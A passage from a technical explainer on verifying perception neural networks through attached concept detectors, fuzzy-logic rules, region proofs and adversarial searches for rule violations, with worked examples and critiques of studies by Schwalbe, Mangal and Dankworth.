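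Verifiers therefore usually prove something simpler, for example that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This doesn't require a definition of a stop sign, but a network that always mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs could pass.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a way around the problem for an Audi network that calculates where a car should drive next. The method trains a detector for a property of the input, attaches it close to the network's output, and uses it in place of a formula over pixels. Later work breaks such properties into several concepts.

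### Does the detector work at every distance?

Engineers need to know where a detector works before they use it in a rule. A pedestrian rule that mentions legs is of little use if the network encodes only the legs of nearby people. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) tested for this limitation with legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, a larger network that locates objects.

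Net2Vec's original detectors had an average IoU below 0.05 for parts of objects, a score that a detector could match by marking every pixel. Schwalbe improved them considerably by changing their training. She then estimated each person's height in the image from the positions of their joints, assuming standard body proportions. This worked for about 46% of the annotated people. She used three groups of people, with heights of 20–38%, 38–71% and 71–133% of the image (the tallest people extend beyond its edge). Each group had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every body part.

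Detectors trained on all sizes did about equally well on each group, after allowing for IoU's greater sensitivity to errors on small objects. But Schwalbe gives no figure for this allowance, so it could hide a moderate bias against distant people.

Schwalbe also trained separate detectors for each size group in AlexNet and VGG16. These should have done better than a detector for all sizes if the networks encoded near and distant legs differently, but they sometimes did worse. In the best layers, their concept vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the vectors for distant people differed most. Schwalbe concludes that the networks encode body parts mostly independently of size. However, a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the encodings overlap but are not identical. The tests also cover only the hidden layers, so Mask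 R-CNN could encode distant legs well and still fail to detect a distant pedestrian.

### Rules with degrees of truth

Detectors produce numbers such as 0.9, while ordinary logic works with true and false. Fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "not" to all values from 0 to 1, so engineers don't have to round the numbers, which would make 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The three standard versions all define "not a" as 1 − a, but they define "and" and "or" differently.

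| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is more than 1 |

The stop-sign rule can be read as "not both red and octagonal, or stop sign". Suppose the detectors give 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal", and the network gives 0.3 for "stop sign".

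| Logic | Red and octagonal | Not both | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 + 0.3 − 0.084 = 0.496 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the same network and image break the rule under Gödel logic, obey it under Łukasiewicz logic, and miss the cut-off by 0.004 under product logic. A report that a network obeys a rule therefore means little unless it states the logic and the cut-off.

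Longer rules make the difference larger. If a rule has ten conditions and each detector gives 0.9, the conditions together have a value of 0.9 under Gödel logic and 0.35 under product logic. Under Łukasiewicz logic the value is 10 × 0.9 − 9 = 0, so the rule counts as fully satisfied whatever the network outputs.

Product logic has another common reading of "if", which divides the conclusion's value by the condition's whenever the conclusion's is smaller. If the condition has a value of 0.02 and the conclusion 0.001, the rule gets a value of 0.05, close to a complete violation, although the detectors have found almost nothing. The reading used above gives 0.98. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tried both readings in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* and found that the division-based one caused many false alarms.

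### Legs without a person

Schwalbe and her co-authors tested the rule that eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles belong to a person. They used Mask R-CNN and a smaller network, EfficientDet D1. Both draw boxes around people but have no output for body parts, so the researchers attached body-part detectors. If a pixel has a value of 0.9 for "leg" and 0.1 for "person", the rule's value under product logic is 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19. The low value suggests that the network has missed someone. The check doesn't need ground-truth labels, so a car could run it while driving.

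The researchers counted an image as faulty if a missed person covered at least half the pixels in some 33-by-33 window. The table shows how well the alarm identified such images for EfficientDet after the researchers adjusted the detectors so that their values better matched how often they were right.

| Logic | AUC | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 | F1 at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rounding | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
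| Product | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |

The choice of logic matters a lot at a fixed cut-off, but hardly at all once the researchers tune the cut-off for each logic. Fuzzy logic is therefore mainly useful to people who lack the data to tune the cut-off.

The check is only modestly useful as an alarm for whole images. For Mask R-CNN, about 28% of images appear to have been faulty, so raising the alarm for every image would give an F1 of 0.43. The best version of the check reached 0.47. For EfficientDet, the published scores imply that nearly 60% of images were faulty. Schwalbe and colleagues report a setting that catches 98% of these, with 60% of its alarms correct, but it would flag almost every image. A stricter setting, which catches about 10% of faulty images with 95% of its alarms correct, looks more useful. The check was better at finding the missed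 people within images, with an AUC of 0.83–0.85 for single pixels.

The results were modest partly because the detectors were weak. Their IoU ranged from 0.06 for ankles in EfficientDet to 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN. Still, inspecting the lowest-scoring images revealed failures that developers could work on. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people. Mask R-CNN also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. If a detector finds an arm on a puppet, a network that correctly reports no person breaks the rule.

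### Proving a rule for a region

Testing a rule on photographs shows only whether it holds for those photographs. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) tried to prove rules for every point in a region of a network's activation space. The rules compare concepts, such as "if the answer is 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears".

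The researchers tested a ResNet18 that distinguishes ten kinds of animals and vehicles with 96.7% accuracy. Like Canizales and colleagues, they measured concepts with CLIP's encodings of captions and a linear map into CLIP's space. Here the map starts from the network's last 512 activations. They called a concept relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's images showed it. Trucks had 6 relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, and pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons. The ten classes had 522 comparisons in total, and the researchers tried to prove only those that held for over 95% of the training images.

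The proof concerns the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each class. A solver searches for activations within given ranges that produce the answer "truck" while "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". The search takes only a few seconds because all the conditions are linear. Any solution is a counterexample to the rule, and if the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for all activations within those ranges.

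The researchers set each activation's range from its lowest to its highest value over the photographs that the network classified as trucks. As a small example, suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and answers "truck" if a is greater than b. Suppose also that the strength of "wheels" minus that of "ears" is a − 2b + 1.5.

| Photograph | a | b | Wheels minus ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
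| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

All four photographs obey the rule. But the region runs from 1 to 3 for a and from 0 to 2 for b, so it also contains the point (2.1, 2), where the answer is "truck" and the difference is −0.4. The solver would report this point as a counterexample, even if no photograph could produce those activations. Without the fourth photograph, b would only go up to 1, the difference would be at least 0.5 throughout the region, and the solver would prove the rule.

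Mangal and colleagues found the same pattern in the real network. The violations were largest in the regions based on all photographs classified as trucks or cars. Using only correctly classified photographs reduced the violations, and dividing these classes into 10 or 11 smaller regions reduced them further. Three of these smaller regions satisfied every rule, but each contained only one point. The researchers conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

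Such a proof can fail to cover new photographs. Suppose the ranges come from 2,100 images, about as many as each class has for training. A new image then has a 2 in 2,101 chance of falling outside the range for a given activation. If 512 activations varied independently, about 39% of new images would fall outside at least one range. Real activations are correlated, so the true share is probably lower, but a monitor would still have to check each image before anyone relied on the proof.

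A proof can also succeed without showing any link between the concepts and the answer. In the smaller region of the example, "wheels" is stronger than "ears" at every point, whether or not the answer is "truck", so the proof would still succeed if the network's last layer were replaced with random weights. An auditor can test for this by removing the condition about the answer and running the solver again. If counterexamples appear, the original proof is informative, because it shows that any change within the region that makes "ears" stronger than "wheels" also stops the network from answering "truck".

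Finally, the proof depends on how well the direction that stands for "wheels" matches the word. The linear map captured about 79% of the variation in CLIP's encodings. Dankworth and colleagues object that CLIP can be imprecise about words for things that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon", a serious weakness for traffic signs. They also point out that simple concepts may be easier to read from earlier layers than from the one used in the proof.

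### Searching for images that break a rule

Dankworth and colleagues look for violations of a rule instead of proving it. They start with an ordinary image and make small pixel changes that lower the rule's fuzzy value. Existing methods for misleading networks also work here, using the rule's value in place of a class score.

To break the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", the search has to change the network's answer while both detectors remain active. Every violation is therefore also an ordinary wrong answer, but many wrong answers don't break the rule, for instance when the "red" detector switches off. A rule such as "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign" can reveal cases that ordinary tests miss, where the network still answers "stop sign" after the "octagonal" detector has switched off.

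Dankworth and colleagues then retrained the networks on equal numbers of original and altered images. Their comparison included images altered in the ordinary way to change the answer, and images altered to make the network obey the rules more, which served as a control. The table gives F1 scores on traffic signs for networks that had first learned the shortcut with the coloured rectangles.

| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary | Rule-breaking | Rule-obeying |
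|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

All three kinds of retraining greatly reduced the harm from the shortcut. Retraining on rule-breaking images improved on retraining with ordinary ones by at most 0.02. For ResNet-8, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so the clearest gain is the 0.013 for the vision transformer. The control did no better than ordinary retraining there, which suggests that the direction of the rules matters a little. The study has no comparison with networks retrained on unaltered images alone, so some of the large improvement may come from further training.

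The researchers also tested how well networks trained without the rectangles resisted ordinary misleading changes. Retraining on rule-breaking images raised F1 on the altered traffic signs from at most 0.114 to between 0.664 and 0.938. Ordinary retraining, which had the advantage of using the same kind of change, did about as well or better, with the largest gap for the vision transformer (0.866 against 0.689).

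In another experiment, a small language model learned to recognise memory errors in code. Retraining it on rule-breaking examples raised its F1 from 0.569 to 0.587, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Ordinary retraining lowered its F1 to 0.423.

Any violation the search finds is a real image that breaks the rule as written, but the search can miss violations because it follows only some paths from some starting images. The solver used by Mangal and colleagues covers every point in its region, but its counterexamples may not correspond to any image. An auditor could run the search first and attempt a proof only for the rules where it finds no violation.

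### Obeying a rule without using it

A violation can result from an error in the detector rather than in the network. In the networks trained on unmodified traffic signs, detectors for shapes and colours were nearly perfect on artificial signs, but the F1 of the detector for the word STOP ranged from 0.904 in VGG-16 to 0.196 in the vision transformer. In the earlier version of their paper, Dankworth and colleagues expected that it would generally be easier to mislead a detector than to make the network break its own logic. A search could therefore find many violations in which only the detector was wrong. Training a second detector on another layer would help identify these cases, since a change that misleads only one detector probably reveals a weakness in that detector.

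The opposite error is more dangerous for an audit. Unlike the scores in a concept bottleneck, an attached detector's output plays no part in the network's decision, so the detectors and the network's answer can agree simply because both are right, even if the network recognises stop signs by a coloured rectangle. Dankworth and colleagues measured compliance, the share of rules satisfied over all images, for networks trained with and without the rectangles.

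| Network | F1, normal training | F1, with rectangles | Compliance, normal training | Compliance, with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.937 | 0.925 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 | 0.941 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.827 | 0.869 |

Rule compliance differs little between the two groups. The vision transformer trained with rectangles got most signs wrong, yet its outputs complied with the rules more often than those of the version that got most signs right.

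The form of the rules explains much of this. Each of the eight rules states that a sign belongs to a certain class if and only if it has certain concepts. If the detectors never found anything, a network that gives one answer per image could break at most one rule per image, the one for the class it chose. Its compliance would be at least 7/8, or 0.875, which is higher than either vision transformer achieved. Something close to this happened when the researchers retrained VGG-16 while keeping its detectors fixed. The average F1 of the detectors for symbols and lettering fell from 0.653 to below 0.05, and compliance rose from 0.910 to about 0.955.

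The rules can be wrong too. One of the eight defines a no-entry sign as a white circle with a red border, which also describes a speed-limit sign. A network with perfect detectors that correctly recognises a 30 speed-limit sign therefore satisfies the rule for that sign but violates the rule for no entry.

A more informative measure would count only the images that meet a rule's condition. Suppose the detectors find "red" and "octagonal" together in 20 of 1,000 images, and the network answers "stop sign" for 15 of them. Its answers fit the rule on 99.5% of all images, but on only 75% of those that meet the condition. Even 100% on those images would not show that the network uses colour and shape. To show this, the auditor would need artificial signs that combine the concepts freely, or a removal test.
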